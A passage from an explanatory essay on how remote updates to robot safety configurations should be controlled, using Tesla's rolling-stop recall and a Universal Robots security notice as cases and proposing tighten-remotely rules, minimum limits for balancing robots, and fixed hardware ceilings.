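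Tesla's case concerned cars running Full Self-Driving (Beta), a test version of its driver-assistance software. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent an over-the-air update that introduced a "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 miles per hour (2.5 metres per second) without stopping. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a car could do this only if the feature was switched on in its settings, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

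Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January, 15 months after the release, to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, the correction was also to go out over the air, starting in early February.

Tesla had first released the rolling stop only to a limited early-access group. Starting with a small group doesn't help if reviewers are looking for malfunctions, because the feature worked as its designers intended. Someone outside the company had to object. The parallel with robots is again imperfect, because the rolling stop was a driving manoeuvre rather than a limit enforced by separate hardware, and each car had a driver who could brake. A person reaching across a workbench has no equivalent control and may not know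 that an update arrived overnight.

A site can protect itself against deliberate changes by holding its own signing key for safety configurations. This is a more reliable defence than EU law, because the Machinery Regulation does not specifically require local confirmation.

### What remote repair requires

The best argument for remote changes is that some faults are dangerous and must be fixed quickly. A Universal Robots notice reports that some network services kept running while the screen showed them as disabled. An outside party could connect to one of these services and move the arm while an operator is using the pendant within its reach, which could injure the operator. Several other things would have to go wrong first, including a user opening ports that are closed by default. The company considers an accident unlikely and knows of none. The remedy is to install version 5.25.1 or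 higher.

Repairing robots on site is slower than updating them remotely. At half an hour per visit, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need more than six days to repair 1,000 arms, not counting travel, and the fault would remain at the last site until the end. Tesla removed the rolling stop from its cars without requiring owners to visit a workshop.

But the fix in the Universal Robots notice is a software update, with no change to speed or force limits. Most security flaws will be fixed the same way. They justify a fleet channel that can quickly update the main computer, but they are a much weaker reason to let that channel write safety parameters.

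Some faults call for new limits. A manufacturer might discover that worn brakes lengthen an arm's stopping distance, so the arm urgently needs a lower speed limit until somebody replaces them. It is hard to think of an ordinary arm that would become dangerous within days unless its owner raised its speed limit. Owners usually raise a limit to get more work done, and that can wait for a technician.

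Local approval has an advantage that no remote system fully replaces. The person at the robot can see that somebody has moved the workbench, or that a new colleague now stands where the fence used to be, though they may not look. SEW-Eurodrive tells technicians to compare the flashing pattern of a light on the drive with the expected pattern before they log in. This is a good precaution against configuring the wrong drive, but the software cannot verify that the technician looked at the light.

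### Tighten remotely, loosen only on site

A simple rule would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The safety controller accepts a remote change if every new limit is at least as strict as the one in force. Any other change needs someone at the robot. The safety controller has to make this comparison itself, because if the main computer made it, a false update there could skip it.

For a single number such as speed or force, the comparison is trivial. A complete safety configuration is more difficult:

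| Proposed change | Is it stricter? | Accept remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit from 0.6 to 0.4 metres per second | Yes | Yes |
| Lower the speed limit but raise the force limit | Partly | No |
| Enlarge the scanner field in which a person stops the robot | Yes | Yes, if the old field lies wholly inside the new one |
| Enter different dimensions for the tool | Neither stricter nor looser | No |
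| Reverse the meaning of a signal from the safety PLC | Neither stricter nor looser | No |

The changes in the last two rows are the risky ones because a controller that compared only the limits would let them through. If the configuration describes a tool as 10 centimetres shorter than it is, the real tool can reach 10 centimetres past a virtual wall that nobody has moved. If a robot and its safety PLC are configured differently on whether a high signal means "stop", the robot may keep moving even though each device is following its own settings. The safe default is for the controller to refuse any change that it cannot show to be stricter.

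The rule as stated also prevents the manufacturer from reversing its own change remotely. If it lowers the speed limit on 1,000 arms as a precaution that proves unnecessary, someone has to visit all 1,000 to restore it. Under a better version of the rule, each arm stores the last limits that a person approved on site, and remote changes can raise or lower the active limits but never beyond those values. An arm approved on site for 0.6 metres per second could be lowered to 0.3 and raised back to 0.6 remotely, but raising it to 0.7 would still require a visit.

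An intruder could still use this version to set every limit close to zero and halt the whole fleet. That would mean a costly day for a factory, but it is much better than 1,000 arms without speed limits. The halt itself may be dangerous in a hospital that relies on robots to deliver medicine. Long stoppages also tempt people to bypass whatever is causing them.

### When a stricter limit is the dangerous one

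The rule is based on the assumption that a slower, weaker or stopped robot is always safer. This is mostly true of an arm bolted to a bench, but an arm that stops with somebody's hand trapped under it may keep the hand trapped. If a new virtual wall takes effect while the arm is on the wrong side of it, the arm may stop at once, wherever it is, and stay there until somebody moves it back. The safety controller should therefore apply even a stricter configuration only when the arm is at rest in a known position.

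A robot that balances on two legs needs speed to stay upright. A simple model treats the robot as a weight on top of a leg of constant height. A push sets the body moving at speed *v*, and the robot has to put its other foot down far enough ahead to bring the body to rest. The body accelerates as it tips, so a later step has to be a longer one. For a robot that starts with its feet together and stops within one step, the foot has to land at a distance of

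(*v*/*ω*) × e^(*ωT*)

where *T* is the duration of the step and *ω* is the square root of gravity divided by the height of the body's centre of mass. Dividing by *T* gives the average speed of the foot. That speed is lowest when *T* = 1/*ω*, and its value there is e × *v*, or about 2.7 times the speed of the push.

After a push that moves the body at 0.5 metres per second, the robot's foot must average at least 1.4 metres per second to catch it in one step. If an engineer remotely lowers the limit on foot speed from 2 metres per second to 1, the robot can no longer do this and may fall. A real robot can also use its ankles and arms to keep its balance, but the lower limit can still make it fall. If the robot weighs 35 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 172 joules (35 × 9.81 × 0.5), whereas an arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass has 5 joules of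 kinetic energy at 1 metre per second.

For such a robot, the tighten-only rule needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The person who approves the configuration on site would set a range, for example 1.6 to 2 metres per second for the feet, and remote changes would have to stay within it. If the manufacturer urgently needs the robot to do less, it can limit the tasks the robot accepts, or have it sit down before switching off its motors, because cutting the power while it is standing would make it fall.

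### Limits that no update can reach

A fixed ceiling works differently from all of these rules, because it doesn't depend on who approved what. The robot obeys whichever is lower, the configured limit or the ceiling:

permitted speed = min(configured limit, ceiling)

If a bad update raised an arm's speed limit from 0.25 to 5 metres per second, the top of the range in Hyundai's table, the arm could move with 400 times the intended kinetic energy. A ceiling of 1 metre per second would limit this to 16 times the intended energy, which would reduce the potential harm but not eliminate it.

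The ceiling is hard to choose because manufacturers sell the same arm for fenced cells and open benches. A ceiling low enough for the bench would make the arm too slow for many customers who use fences. Manufacturers could offer the arm with different motors or gears, so that the bench version physically cannot move fast. They could also put a coded plug inside the cabinet to select one of two ceilings. The integrator would fit the plug for the lower ceiling when the arm will work near people, and changing it would require opening the cabinet. The plug must be wired directly to the safety controller, and updates must not be able to change the controller's code for reading it.

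Speed, force and joint range are good candidates for a ceiling of this kind, and older arms had a metal stop to limit joint range. Virtual walls and scanner fields cannot have one because they have to follow the layout of the room, so somebody can still change them.

Unchangeable code also makes mistakes harder to fix. If the engineers set the ceiling too high, or a balancing robot later turns out to need faster steps than it allows, no update can correct it and the manufacturer has to replace parts. This is a reason to keep the ceilings simple, perhaps one number for speed and another for force, with a generous margin for balance, and to leave finer limits to the safety configuration. A fixed ceiling would most benefit robots that keep their limits in ordinary software, since they have no separate safety controller to reject a bad update.
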